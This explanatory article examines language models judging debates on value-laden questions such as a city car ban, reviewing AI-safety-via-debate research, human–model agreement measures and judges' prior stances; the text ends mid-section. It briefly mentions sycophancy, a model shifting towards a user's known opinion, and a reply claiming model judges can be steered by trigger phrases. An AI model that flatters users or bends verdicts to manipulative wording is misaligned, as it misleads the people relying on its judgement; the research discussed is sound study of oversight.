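# Language models as judges of debates on subjective and value-laden questions

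## Model judges, debates and questions with no answer key

A model judge is a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, that reads arguments on a question and returns a verdict, which may be a winning side, a tie or a pair of scores. Researchers use model judges to train other models, rank them and check their work, largely because human readers are slow and expensive. People can check a verdict on an arithmetic or chemistry question against the correct answer. But many of the questions people argue about, such as whether a city should ban private cars from its centre, have no answer key, meaning no agreed correct answer.

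A verdict in favour of the ban could mean that the ban is the right policy. It could also mean only that the ban's advocate argued better, or that most human readers of the same debate would have favoured the ban. These readings are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

### From two debaters to a verdict

In a debate on the car ban, Debater A argues for the ban and Debater B argues against it. Both debaters are usually language models themselves. They write in turns, and the judge then reads the transcript of their speeches and names a winner.

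In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) ran debates on moral and opinion questions. Each debater had three turns of roughly 200 words. The judge, a small Anthropic model called Claude 3.5 Haiku, received the question, the two possible stances, a line stating which debater held which stance, and the whole transcript. It had to reason step by step about the strengths and weaknesses of the arguments, then name the stance it judged right, using fixed wording.

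Under its prompt, that judge had to determine both which debater made the more convincing case and which stance was right, but the required answer had room only for the stance. These judgements can differ: in the car ban debate, Debater B might argue superbly against the ban, and the judge might still favour the ban because of one point that Debater A made badly. Carro and colleagues count the chosen stance as a win for whichever debater held it, so their win rate doesn't distinguish making the better case from holding the right stance.

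Their debates use pairwise judging, in which the judge sees both sides together and picks one or, where the rules permit, declares a tie. In pointwise judging, the judge scores each side separately. It might give Debater A's speeches 7 out of 10 and Debater B's 6, and a program then compares the scores. A pairwise judge can notice that Debater B misquoted Debater A or skipped A's best argument, while a pointwise judge has little chance of noticing either because it doesn't see A's speeches when it scores B. The drawback of pairwise judging is that one side has to come first on the page, and the order may affect the verdict.

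In consultancy, a single model, the consultant, argues one side to the judge with no opponent. The judge asks questions and, after a few rounds, picks a stance as it would in a debate. A consultant on the car ban might spend three rounds on clean air and quiet streets, and the plumber who needs his van would come up only if the judge thought of him. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) uses consultancy as the baseline for debate. The consultant argues for the correct answer half the time, so a judge who always believes the consultant will be right half the time. The difference in judge accuracy between the two formats on the same questions gives an estimate of what the opponent contributes.

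### The 2018 proposal and questions of value

The use of judged debate to supervise AI systems goes back to *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), written at OpenAI. The paper proposes a game for supervising systems whose work is too hard for people to check directly. Two AI agents see a question and state their answers, which may be the same, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner under an instruction such as "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing." One agent's win is the other's loss, and both train to win. The proposal rests on the claim that lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues present this as an empirical claim that may hold in some settings and fail in others.

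The theoretical argument for debate is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how much computation different problems require. Let H be a judge who can make only quick checks, returning 1 for a true statement and 0 for a false one. Alone, this judge can answer only easy questions, H(q). With one adviser who supplies a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Adding an opponent who may choose any reply y changes the form to ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that some claim x survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds another ∃ or ∀. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the size of the question, perfect debaters can lead the same limited judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The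 judge sees only one path through the tree of possible arguments, which is enough because each debater picks the line most damaging to the other.

All of this depends on H returning the correct bit at the end of the path. A debate about a mathematical proof might end with one line of algebra, which H can check quickly. But the last statement in a debate about the car ban might be that cleaner air for residents matters more than longer journeys for commuters, and H has no quick check that gives a 1 or a 0 for that.

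The one experiment Irving and colleagues reported also had an answer key. The judge, a weak image classifier, saw only a few pixels of a handwritten digit. One agent revealed pixels to support the true digit, and the other revealed pixels to support a false one. The judge was 59.4% accurate with six random pixels and 88.9% accurate with six pixels chosen by the debaters.

They were more guarded about questions of value. They wrote that a sceptic could accept debate for telling cats from dogs and still doubt it for complex moral questions, and they asked whether argument can move people away from moral sentiments that were wrong at the start. They suggested testing this on a subject where unaided people show bias, by checking how the bias changes as the debate grows from one step to two or three. They left such experiments to future work and thought fairness might be a suitable subject.

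Calling a moral sentiment wrong requires a standard. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell (2019) propose reflective equilibrium, philosophy's term for the view a person would reach with unlimited time, full knowledge and their biases pointed out to them. They doubt that the concept is well defined for real people. They also expect disagreement between individuals and cultures to remain in reflective equilibrium, and the correct answer to some questions may, they note, be local to a community. A city of cyclists and a city of commuters could both reach reflective equilibrium on a car ban and still disagree. In such cases, Irving and Askell want an AI system to recognise the disagreement and either choose something reasonable on every view or leave the decision to people.

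The 2018 rules leave some room for that outcome. Debaters choose their own answers and may agree, and the judge should reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully defends that admission. Under Carro and colleagues' stricter rules, the second debater must take the opposite stance, neither may concede, and the judge must choose between the two. The judge will therefore name a winner on the car ban even if it would otherwise rate the question as evenly balanced.

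Current practice also differs from the 2018 proposal in who judges the debate. In the proposal's worked example, two agents debate the question "Where should I go on vacation?" One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Debate can handle this matter of taste because the judge is the person taking the holiday, so her preferences determine the right answer. A language model in her place lacks that authority unless it can predict what she would say. Irving and colleagues did foresee models standing in for people, but they proposed training those models to predict human verdicts and checking them by showing the same debates to both models and people. Carro and colleagues instead use a general-purpose model with default settings and instruct it to be objective.

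Irving raised a related worry, which he called unresolved, in the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019). If a judge needs human-level judgement before it can train debaters, someone must first give it human values, which is much of what debate was supposed to help with. Irving and Askell also suggest that debate may improve on a good judge and make a biased one worse, though they offer this only as an intuition.

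### What people do with the verdicts

In self-play training, debaters argue against copies of themselves, and the judge's verdict serves as the reward, which makes winning arguments more likely in future. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) report in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* that this training makes judges more accurate, which can only be measured on questions with an answer key. The same procedure would also run on a question without one, such as the car ban, and it would push the debaters towards whatever the judge finds convincing.

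Researchers can also use verdicts to rank models. Carro and colleagues had four models debate each other and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each model argued both stances because some stances are easier to defend. If models A and B have ratings E_A and E_B, the predicted chance that A beats B is 1 / (1 + 10^((E_B − E_A)/400)), so a model with a 100-point lead is predicted to win about 64% of the time. On questions with no answer key, the rating measures how well a model persuades one particular judge.

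A third use is oversight, where one model supervises another's work or decisions. Rahman and colleagues study model judges with this use in mind, on the grounds that automated systems increasingly handle tasks where biased judgement could do harm.

In *LLM-judged policy debates*, the economist Robin Hanson considers a more public use for model judges. He argues that conventional opinion on many policies conflicts with details that experts know, and that experts who point this out face accusations of political bias. Language models tend to repeat the conventional opinion when asked a simple question, but they also contain most of those details. Hanson thinks that, for now, people are less likely to accuse the models of bias than experts.

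Hanson's draft procedure starts with a policy claim, two willing debaters and a model as judge. The debaters and the model each write an initial position of under 100 words or so, perhaps with a score from 0 to 100. Each debater then submits an analysis of up to about 2,000 words that cites expert results, and the model responds with its own analysis and a revised position. They repeat this exchange twice more, and the model's last position is the verdict. Hanson expects three cycles to be enough to force the model to address conflicts between its first answer and the expert findings.

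For the car ban, this could work well on the parts that experts have studied, such as effects on traffic or air quality. It is less clear that it could settle how to weigh those effects. Hanson suggests that the participants might agree beforehand on a framework, such as economic efficiency, and train the model on it. That would make the verdict easier to check, but only by settling the dispute over values before the debate begins. A resident who thinks that streets belong to pedestrians, even if that is economically inefficient, would have no reason to accept the result. According to one reply beneath the post, models are so easy to manipulate that the contest would become a search for phrases that trigger the desired verdict. According to another, all sides already accuse language models of bias, and nobody can refute the charge because outsiders cannot trace how a model reached its answer.

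### Kinds of question that lack an answer key

Moral dilemmas are the most common material in experiments. Of the 300 questions that Carro and colleagues collected, 250 came from two sets of moral scenarios, including one about a scientist who must decide whether to continue work that the military will probably use for mass destruction. Some of the scenarios are hardly dilemmas, such as one about a judge who is offered a large bribe to let a defendant go. There is no official answer, but most people would call a debate verdict in favor of taking the bribe a mistake. The researchers dropped every question on which any of their four debating models changed its answer when the wording changed, which left 145. This probably removed many of the questions on which the models had no settled view.

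Policy disputes such as the car ban mix facts, forecasts and values. A debater can look up how much traffic fell in a city that has already tried a ban. Whether shops in this city would lose trade is a forecast, and whether cleaner air is worth that loss is a value judgement. A reader cannot tell from a single verdict on the ban which of these decided it.

Matters of taste, like the choice between Alaska and Bali, have an answer for each person but none that holds for everyone. Unsolved factual questions have an answer, or will have one, that nobody knows yet. Examples include an unproved conjecture in mathematics and whether artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, is a threat to humanity. The second example is from the remaining 50 questions in Carro and colleagues' collection, which ask for opinions on contentious subjects. Time may provide an answer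 to that question, though not to the scientist's dilemma.

These questions differ from factual claims that people still dispute after the evidence has settled them. Rahman and colleagues used 121 claims about COVID-19, for example that homemade cloth masks block bacteria and viruses less well than surgical ones. People hold strong and opposed views on such claims, and the researchers recruited human judges from both camps. But experts had checked each claim against scientific journal articles, so every verdict was right or wrong by that standard. The car ban question has no such answer key, even though it may provoke far less anger than masks did.

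### Whether to test debate on such questions

Researchers disagree about whether these questions belong in experiments on debate. Rahman and colleagues screened their claims against six criteria from earlier work on oversight, one of which was that reliable sources can verify the claim. They do not argue for this criterion at length, but their results show its value. Because the claims could be verified, they could report that human judges ended up correct in 70.1% of debates and 60.0% of consultancies, and could distinguish judges the arguments had corrected from those they had misled. Nobody can make that distinction for a judge who starts out in favour of the car ban and ends up opposed, because the record shows only that the judge was persuaded.

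Carro and colleagues accept that their questions fail the criterion and that they cannot compute a judge's accuracy. But they argue that if developers are to train models through debate, researchers should test it in varied settings, including moral and subjective ones. Poor training signals on subjective questions can strengthen biases or sycophancy, which is a model's tendency to shift towards an opinion it knows someone holds. They add that the 2018 paper itself called for this research.

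The reply seems right that testing is needed, but a difficulty remains. Calling a training signal poor requires some idea of a good one, and on a subjective question people disagree about what a good one would be. Irving offered a partial solution in the Future of Life Institute interview. He said that a test of debate on normative questions does need "a source of truth", but that researchers can sometimes find one without knowing the whole answer. They can take a question on which two experts agree, toss a coin to decide which expert must argue the false side, and see who wins. This would work for the question of how the ban would affect traffic, if transport researchers agree on the answer, but not for whether the ban is worth having.

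His other method can also be used on questions with no answer key. Suppose two résumés are identical except that the name on one sounds white and the name on the other sounds black. We can tell that the name should make no difference without knowing whether the applicant deserves the job, so a debater who wins by exploiting the name has exposed a fault in the judging. The same reasoning applies to the car ban. If a judge reads the same arguments twice, with only the debaters' names exchanged, and changes its verdict, it has made an error whatever the right policy on cars may be. If the verdict stays the same, the judge has passed a test of consistency, but the verdict may still reflect only the judge's own opinion of cars.

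## Agreement between model judges and human judges

Researchers often compare a model judge's verdicts with those of people who read the same debate. But people disagree about who won, so researchers first have to decide what counts as matching them.

### Four standards for a verdict

Suppose 100 people read the car ban debate, and 60 name the ban's advocate as the winner. Under a majority standard, a model judge is correct only if it also picks the advocate. Under a spread standard, it should reproduce the 60–40 split, either by picking the advocate in about 60 of 100 runs or by estimating that 60% of readers would.

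The other two standards do not use the human vote as a target. An argument standard requires the judge to decide who argued better, whatever it would otherwise conclude about private cars. A consistency standard requires its verdict to stay the same when only irrelevant features change, such as the debaters' names or the order of their speeches.

Competitive debating relies on the argument standard. The World Schools Debating Championships ask judges to decide as an "ordinary intelligent voter" would. WSDC's *Judge Training* (2023) also asks them to set aside their personal opinion of the motion. The world championships for universities also have a written manual, which explains that judges rely more on intuition and local custom without a clear statement of shared norms (WUDC, 2023).

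A judge who follows these rules still needs some idea of what makes an argument good. *Can Language Models Recognize Convincing Arguments?* (Rescala, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) takes three accounts from the literature on argument. A good argument may be one that convinces people, one that reaches its conclusion from premises that are acceptable in themselves, or one that helps resolve the disagreement. In a debate about banning all private cars, a moving story about a child with asthma could do very well on the first account but poorly on the second, because it does little to support a total ban.

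The four standards can conflict. If most of the 100 readers own cars and vote for the side they already favoured, a judge that follows the majority breaks the argument standard. If readers tend to favour whoever speaks last, a judge can match them fully only by doing the same, which breaks the consistency standard. A judge that has to name one side faces a similar problem with the spread standard, because it can reproduce a 60–40 division only by giving different verdicts on identical transcripts. A judge that always sides with the ban meets the consistency standard but breaks the argument standard.

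### What a 55–45 split does to the measures

The conflict between the majority and the spread is easiest to see when people are almost evenly divided. Suppose that 55% of human judges favour the ban's advocate and 45% favour the opponent, and that the model judge picks the advocate every time. It agrees with the majority in 100% of runs. To measure how far it is from the human split, we can use the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares two probability distributions P and Q with their midpoint M = (P + Q)/2:

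JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ log₂(qᵢ/mᵢ)

The result is 0 bits when the distributions are identical and 1 bit when they do not overlap. Here P is (0.55, 0.45), Q is (1, 0) and M is (0.775, 0.225). The first sum is about 0.178 and the second is about 0.368, so the divergence, which is half their total, is about 0.27 bits.

The same calculation for other judges of this debate gives some odd results:

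| How the model judge decides | Agreement with the majority | Divergence from the human split |
|---|---|---|
| Always picks the advocate | 100% | 0.27 bits |
| Always picks the opponent | 0% | 0.35 bits |
| Tosses a fair coin | 50% | 0.002 bits |
| Picks the advocate in 55% of runs | 55% | 0 bits |

The coin comes very close to the human split, although its verdicts don't depend on the debate. On a debate that divides people 95 to 5, the coin's divergence would rise to about 0.21 bits, while the divergence of a judge who always picked the majority side would fall to about 0.03. A test of the spread standard therefore needs many debates with different splits. Otherwise, a judge could pass by treating every question as evenly split.

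The choice of measure can also change which model researchers choose as a judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) tested this with five models that rated online comments for toxicity. They used a related measure, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, whose value depends on the order in which the distributions of human and model ratings are compared. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the best judge in one order and Mistral Small in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet also had the highest agreement with the majority rating.

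Part of the problem was the human ratings. One group of ratings combined "not toxic" with "hard to say", so nobody could tell how many of those raters would also have accepted "toxic" as a reasonable answer. Guerdan and colleagues tried several assumptions about that share and found that the choice of assumption changed which model best matched people's decisions to allow or suppress comments. If none of those raters would have accepted "toxic", Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched people on 61% of comments and Mistral Small on 6%. If 30% would have, the figures were 55% and 84%.

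Human verdicts on debates are also ambiguous when the voting form offers only two sides. A 55–45 vote on the car ban might come from 100 people with firm views, or from 100 people who thought the debate was even and had to pick a side. Guerdan and colleagues prove that forced choices alone cannot distinguish such cases, even if no rater makes a mistake. The form can address this by letting raters mark every answer they find reasonable, or by adding an option for those who find both reasonable. The number of raters also matters. In simulations by Guerdan and colleagues, decisions based on a single rating per item differed from those of the whole population on 30% of items.

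### Ratings of single speeches

The most detailed comparison of model judges with human judges on debate material concerns speeches, not whole debates. *Debatable Intelligence* (Sternlicht, Gera and colleagues, 2025) used 631 opening speeches on 76 topics, such as whether to ban anonymous posts online. Earlier researchers had collected the speeches to evaluate Project Debater, an IBM system built to debate people. Expert human debaters gave 152 of the speeches, and the other 479 came from Project Debater and simpler automatic methods. Some of the simpler methods generated the whole text with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, while others combined arguments that people had written. The speeches averaged about 614 words.

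Fifteen experienced annotators rated from 1 to 5 how far they agreed that each speech was a good opening speech in support of the topic. Sternlicht and colleagues gave 23 models a prompt based on the same instructions. The models included several sizes of the open Llama and Qwen models, Claude 3.5 and 3.7, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, and OpenAI's reasoning models o3, o3-mini and o4-mini.

The researchers measured agreement with weighted kappa and Kendall's tau-c. In its basic form, kappa is (p_o − p_e)/(1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed rate of agreement and p_e is the rate expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each score. Weighted kappa treats a difference between 4 and 5 as a smaller disagreement than one between 1 and 5. For each pair of annotators who had rated at least 50 of the same speeches, the researchers replaced one annotator with a model, then did the same with the other,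 and averaged the results. Kendall's tau-c measures how closely the model's ordering of all the speeches matches the ordering by average human score.

Several models agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with each other, as measured by kappa, and Qwen-2.5-72B did slightly better. Models with fewer than 7 billion parameters did poorly. Above that size, the ranking was less predictable. Two small Qwen models had higher kappa than GPT-4o, and o3 agreed with people less than its general ability would suggest. Asking for reasons before the score slightly improved agreement for most of the larger models and reduced it for some of the smaller ones.

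The two measures sometimes ranked the models differently. Llama-3.1-8B had a higher kappa than the much larger Llama-3.1-70B but a lower tau. Sternlicht and colleagues attribute this to the range of scores each model used. A model that ranks speeches well can still have a low kappa if it consistently scores them lower than people do.

The stronger models scored speeches more harshly than people did. Qwen-2.5-72B gave the human experts' speeches about 4 on average, close to the human average, but gave the GPT-2 speeches about 1.5, almost two points below it. Other strong models followed the same pattern, ranking the sources of speeches much as people did, with correlations between 0.85 and 0.92, but leaving a wider gap between the scores of good and bad speeches. Sternlicht and colleagues suggest that strong models may be more decisive, and that averaging 15 people's scores may smooth out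 individuals' extreme scores.

Taking the same number of points off every speech would not change pointwise verdicts, but these models took far more off some kinds of speech than others. People scored the GPT-2 speeches well under one point below the experts' speeches, while Qwen-2.5-72B scored them about two and a half points below. In a debate between GPT-2 and an expert, people and the model would usually pick the same winner. But a system that used the size of the gap, for example as a training reward, would get a very different signal from the model than from people.

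Model judges' ratings can correlate highly with human ratings without agreeing closely with them. Outside debate, *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 model judges against human ratings and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80. Only 27 of those also had kappa scores that the researchers counted as human-like or better.

### Picking the winner of a debate

Rescala and colleagues had already compared models with human voters on complete debates. They used 833 political debates from debate.org, a now-closed website where users debated each other and other users voted. Each voter recorded which side made the more convincing arguments and, separately, which side they agreed with before and after reading, although voters may not have kept the two judgments apart in their own minds.

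The models had to name the side with the more convincing arguments or declare a tie, and the researchers compared each answer with the majority vote. GPT-4 matched the majority in 60.50% of debates, about as often as individual voters did (60.69%). GPT-3.5 matched it in 42.74%, Mistral 7B in 37.69% and Llama 2 in 24.91%, which is below the 33.3% expected from random answers.

The level of agreement among human voters is a modest standard for the models to meet. Debates had fewer than six votes on average, and some had only three, so one more vote could have changed the majority. The paper also describes the human figure in two ways, once as agreement with the other voters and once as agreement with the overall majority. If the majority included the voter's own vote, the human figure is somewhat too high. The voters were also not typical of the public. The models may have seen some of the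 debates in training. Rescala and colleagues asked GPT-4 for 100 excerpts and could not obtain complete ones, but they accept that this does not rule out earlier exposure.

The same study also tested whether a model could predict which side a particular voter would agree with after reading a debate, given facts such as the voter's age, party and religion. For 751 votes on abortion, gay marriage and capital punishment, GPT-4 was right 44.38% of the time and paid human workers were right 39.86% of the time. Both results are closer to chance than to GPT-4's accuracy in identifying convincing arguments, though that test used different debates. A model can match an audience's overall verdict without being good at predicting the views of its individual members.

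*Evaluating the Performance of Large Language Models via Debates* (Moniri, Hassani and Dobriban, 2024) used GPT-4's verdicts on debates to rank nine models. The models debated each other on 25 open-ended topics, such as whether alternative energy can replace fossil fuels. Each pair debated every topic twice, swapping roles, and a model won the topic only if it won both debates. The researchers compared the final ranking with that of Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' preferences between their responses. The two rankings put three of the 36 pairs of models in opposite order, a normalised Kendall tau distance (the share of pairs ordered differently) of 0.0833.

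Rankings can agree this closely even when many individual verdicts are doubtful, because errors in both directions cancel out over 50 debates. Llama-2-70b won both debates against Llama-2-7b on nine of the 25 topics, and neither model won both on the other 16. On those 16 topics, the result may have depended on which side each model argued or on the speaking order, or the judge may have declared draws.

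Moniri and colleagues also asked three student volunteers to judge the 50 debates between Llama-2-13b and Llama-2-70b. The students agreed with GPT-4 on 43, 41 and 38 of them, an average of 81.3%. When Llama-3-70b replaced GPT-4 as judge for Llama-2-13b's contests with the eight other models, the overall winner changed in only one contest.

Moniri and colleagues argue that having debaters swap roles makes the contest fair no matter how weak the judge is. This seems right for a judge that prefers one side of a topic or one place in the speaking order. It does not help when a judge prefers a certain style, since a debater keeps its style when it changes sides. They partly concede this when they write that a weak judge rewards the model that convinces the judge it is accurate, which may not be the more accurate model, and that the same is true of human judges.

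Later researchers have made more demanding comparisons with human judges. Picking a winner doesn't show how good each side was, and *Debatable Intelligence* was one response to this limit. *Can LLMs Beat Humans in Debating?* (2024) used a model judge alongside three experienced judges of Chinese competitive debate, who voted independently and decided by majority.

*DebateBench* (Tiwari, Seth and colleagues, 2025) compared models' judgments with official results from prestigious tournaments. Three models (o1, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku) received the judging manual and the transcripts of 32 debates, each with four teams and eight speeches, and had to rank the teams and score the speakers. All three had an average error of about 1 in ranking the teams. If that means one place per team, as the researchers' use of mean absolute error suggests, the models did little better than random ordering,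 which would be wrong by 1.25 places on average.

The models' speaker scores came within five points of the official score about 70% of the time. But official scores varied so little, with a standard deviation of 2.69, that a judge who gave every speech the average score would do so at least 71% of the time. Tiwari and colleagues attribute much of the difficulty to the length of the debates. The results are therefore weak evidence about how the same models would judge the short debates in most experiments, and all three models have since been superseded.

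### Whether agreement with people shows good judging

A model judge that always agreed with human judges would also make their mistakes. In the COVID-19 experiment by Rahman and colleagues, human judges had an error rate of 29.9% after debate. Model judges with default settings agreed with people on 67.9% of claims after debate and 52.2% after consultancy.

Human scores may also reflect things other than the arguments. At 13 European university championships and one world championship between 2001 and 2013, men's speaker scores averaged 1.2 points per round higher than women's. This gap alone does not prove that the judges were biased, but a model judge that matched their scores perfectly would reproduce it, whatever its cause. A judge could fully meet the majority standard and still fail the consistency standard if it scored the same speech lower under a woman's name.

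Agreement among models also cannot replace agreement with people. *DS@GT ARC at Touché* (2026) used recent frontier models to judge debates in which the debating system looks up evidence before it replies. The judges often agreed strongly with each other, partly because some came from the same model family. But accuracy estimates based on their consensus did not reliably match the official results. The largest gap was on "Quality", the philosopher Paul Grice's rule that speakers should not say what they believe is false or lack evidence for. This is a serious weakness in a debate judge because a debater can write a fluent speech without any evidence.

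Researchers can test consistency without any human votes. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) reports that model judges' preferences depend heavily on which pair of answers to a question they see. The problem shrank substantially when the judge first wrote down its criteria for the question and then applied them to every pair. In the car ban debate, however, the criteria could favour one side. A judge that listed "shows concern for public health" first would apply it consistently to every transcript, which would help whoever argued for the ban.

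A model can also agree with people on the quality of speeches and still favor one side of a debate. Every speech in *Debatable Intelligence* supported its topic, and none replied to an opponent. A model that rated speeches for the car ban exactly as people do, but took a point off every speech against it, would have passed the paper's test.

Agreement on winners is more informative, but an overall rate doesn't show whether a judge's errors favour one side. Suppose people give 50 of 100 debates to the side in favour of a policy and 50 to the side against, and two model judges each agree with people on 80. The first judge's 20 disagreements are split evenly, ten in each direction, so each side still wins 50 debates. The second judge's 20 disagreements are all debates that people gave to the opponents and the judge gave to the supporters, so the supporters win 70. Researchers therefore need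 to report the disagreements separately for each side before they can call either judge fair.

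## The judge's own opinion on the question

A model judge may have a prior stance, meaning a side it favours before it has seen any arguments. Suppose a model, asked before any debate, answers that a city should ban private cars, and then picks the ban's advocate as the winner in nine debates out of ten. Its prior stance may have decided those verdicts. But the advocate may also have had the better case, and the model may have favoured the ban at the start for the same reasons that later won the debates. A match between the verdicts and the prior stance therefore can't show on its own what caused the verdicts.

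### Asking for an opinion before the debate

To measure a model's prior stance, researchers ask it the question on its own several times and check whether rewording the question changes the answer. Carro and colleagues did this with their four debaters (OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash). They asked each question five times and took the most common answer as the model's stance. They used the entropy −Σ p ln p to measure how much the answers varied across three outcomes, which were the two stances and a refusal to choose. The entropy is 0 if every answer is the same and about 1.10 if the three outcomes are equally common. Average entropy ranged from 0.011 for Claude Sonnet 4 to 0.021 for o3, so the stances were very stable.

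Their prompt, however, told the models to take a clear stance and not be neutral. A model that gives the same answer every time under that instruction can still decline to take sides when neutrality is allowed.

In *Arbiters of Ambivalence*, Radharapu, Revel and colleagues (2025) put the same questions to GPT-4o with and without an explicit neutral option. On policy questions from the website ProCon.org, it was neutral 94% of the time with the option and 78% without it. The figures were 84% and 30% on moral dilemmas, and 73% and 21% on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. GPT-4o itself classified the free-form answers as neutral or not, so the exact sizes of these gaps are uncertain. Still, a researcher's conclusion about whether GPT-4o had a prior stance on these dilemmas would depend heavily on which prompt they used.

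### Neutral answers and one-sided verdicts

The main purpose of Radharapu and colleagues was to find out whether a model that gives balanced answers also gives balanced verdicts. They assembled the No-Consensus Benchmark, about 900 questions from ten datasets, each with two possible stances. The questions fall into seven categories:

- moral dilemmas, such as whether one patient should undergo a paralysing procedure to save four others from paralysis
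- causal ambiguity, such as whether a father who arrived late at school caused his son's injury in a neighbour's car
- short stories with two possible explanations
- unsolved questions, such as whether parallel universes exist
- matters of taste, such as live against recorded music
- controversial questions, including the policy questions from ProCon.org
- cultural and social norms, such as whether it is rude to bite your nails in public

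When a dataset included people's answers, the researchers generally dropped any question on which more than 70% of respondents agreed. A 70–30 split has an entropy of 0.88 bits, close to the 1 bit of an even split. But only four of the ten datasets included human answers. For most of the others, the researchers either relied on the compilers' description of the questions as disputed or judged for themselves.

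The study tested five models from 2023 and 2024: Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o, Mistral 7B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. As an answerer, each model could take either side or call the question debatable. As a judge, it assessed two texts of up to 100 words, one for each stance, which another copy of the model had written. It compared them pairwise, with a tie allowed, and also scored each text separately out of 10. As a debater, it argued against another copy of itself for three rounds, and a further copy judged the transcript in both orders, again with a tie allowed.

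Radharapu and colleagues illustrate the roles with the question of whether a large social circle is better than a few close friends. The answerer takes no side because people differ. The pointwise judge, which scores each option separately, gives the large circle 8 and the close friends 5. The pairwise judge, which compares the two options directly, also prefers the large circle. After a debate, however, the judge chooses the close friends.

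The table gives the share of neutral results (neutral answers, equal scores or ties) in each role. Each figure is a simple average of the ten dataset results that Radharapu and colleagues report.

| Model | Answerer | Pointwise judge | Pairwise judge | Judge of a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 61% | 61% | 6% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 33% | 11% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 61% | 38% | 0.3% | 23% |
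| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 29% | 0.4% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 88% | 33% | 13% | 38% |

Every model took sides more often as a pairwise judge than in any other role. On the ProCon.org questions, Llama 3.1 70B gave a neutral answer 94% of the time when answering but declared a tie in only 0.33% of its pairwise verdicts. The judge also had a neutral option, so the lack of one can't explain the difference.

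Claude 3.5 Haiku was, on average, as neutral in pointwise judging as in answering, but on different questions. On matters of taste, it gave neutral answers 85% of the time and equal scores 34% of the time. On the short stories, it gave neutral answers 17% of the time and equal scores 82% of the time. Equal scores are weak evidence that the model is neutral on a question, because a model that gives high marks to nearly everything can easily produce them. The winning and losing texts were only 1.13 points apart on average.

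Llama 3.1 8B almost never declared a tie between two short texts, but it declared one in 62% of debates overall and in at least 45% on every dataset. A difference this large between two similar tasks probably has more to do with the format or the wording of the prompt than with any view about the questions.

A more basic problem with reading the pairwise verdicts as opinions is that the judge was asked which response was better, considering helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, whereas the answerer was asked for its view. Someone who has no preference between live and recorded music can reasonably find one paragraph about them better than another, and under the argument standard should name a winner. So GPT-4o's fall from 72% neutral as answerer to 11% as pairwise judge doesn't by itself show that its answers concealed an opinion.

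In a smaller test, the researchers replaced each text with a bare "yes" or "no" (or the equivalent) and asked GPT-4o for a verdict. It declared a tie on 98% of the ProCon.org questions and 99% of the questions of taste, but on only 32% of the causal questions and 7% of the short stories. If GPT-4o's opinions on policy were enough on their own to pick winners, it should have declared fewer ties on the ProCon.org questions. Radharapu and colleagues attribute the ties to the shortness of the answers. They may well be right, since two answers can tie because both are bad, and in pointwise judging 584 of the 600 one-word answers to the ProCon.org questions scored 1. Even so, GPT-4o picked a side on about 82% of the same questions when each stance came with an argument, so the arguments must have contributed something to those verdicts.

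### Changing the debaters

If a judge's own opinion decides its verdicts, changing the debaters should make little difference. Radharapu and colleagues had each model judge debates between other models as well as debates between copies of itself. Averaged over the datasets, each judge declared ties at about the same rate whoever was debating. The researchers conclude that judges keep their initial stance and that this stance is probably inherent in the model.

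This seems to go beyond the result, because the rate of ties doesn't show which side won. In 100 debates on the car ban between one pair of debaters, a judge could declare 35 ties and give the other 65 to the side supporting the ban. In 100 debates between another pair, it could again declare 35 ties but give the other 65 to the side opposing the ban. The experiment shows that a judge's readiness to declare a tie is a fairly stable trait, but it is much weaker evidence about which side the judge favours.

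The debates run by Carro and colleagues offer a more direct test. In their simultaneous format, both debaters write each speech without seeing the other's speech from the same round. Each pair of models debated every question twice, swapping stances the second time, so a judge that always chose the same stance on a question would give each debater half the wins. Instead, Claude 3.5 Haiku picked o3 as the winner in 80% of its debates against Gemini 2.0 Flash, 69% against GPT-4o and 61% against Claude Sonnet 4. Neither the judge's prior stance nor the merits of the question can explain these results, since o3 argued both sides.

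More recent models behave similarly on legal questions. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) used 15 appeal cases from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one judge had dissented. They reasoned that no verdict in these cases was uncontroversially right, because competent experts had disagreed. Four models of differing ability acted as advocates, writing arguments for both parties, and 20 judge set-ups, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, decided who should win. Suttle and Lillis assigned the advocates to sides at random, so each should win half the time if the arguments have no effect.

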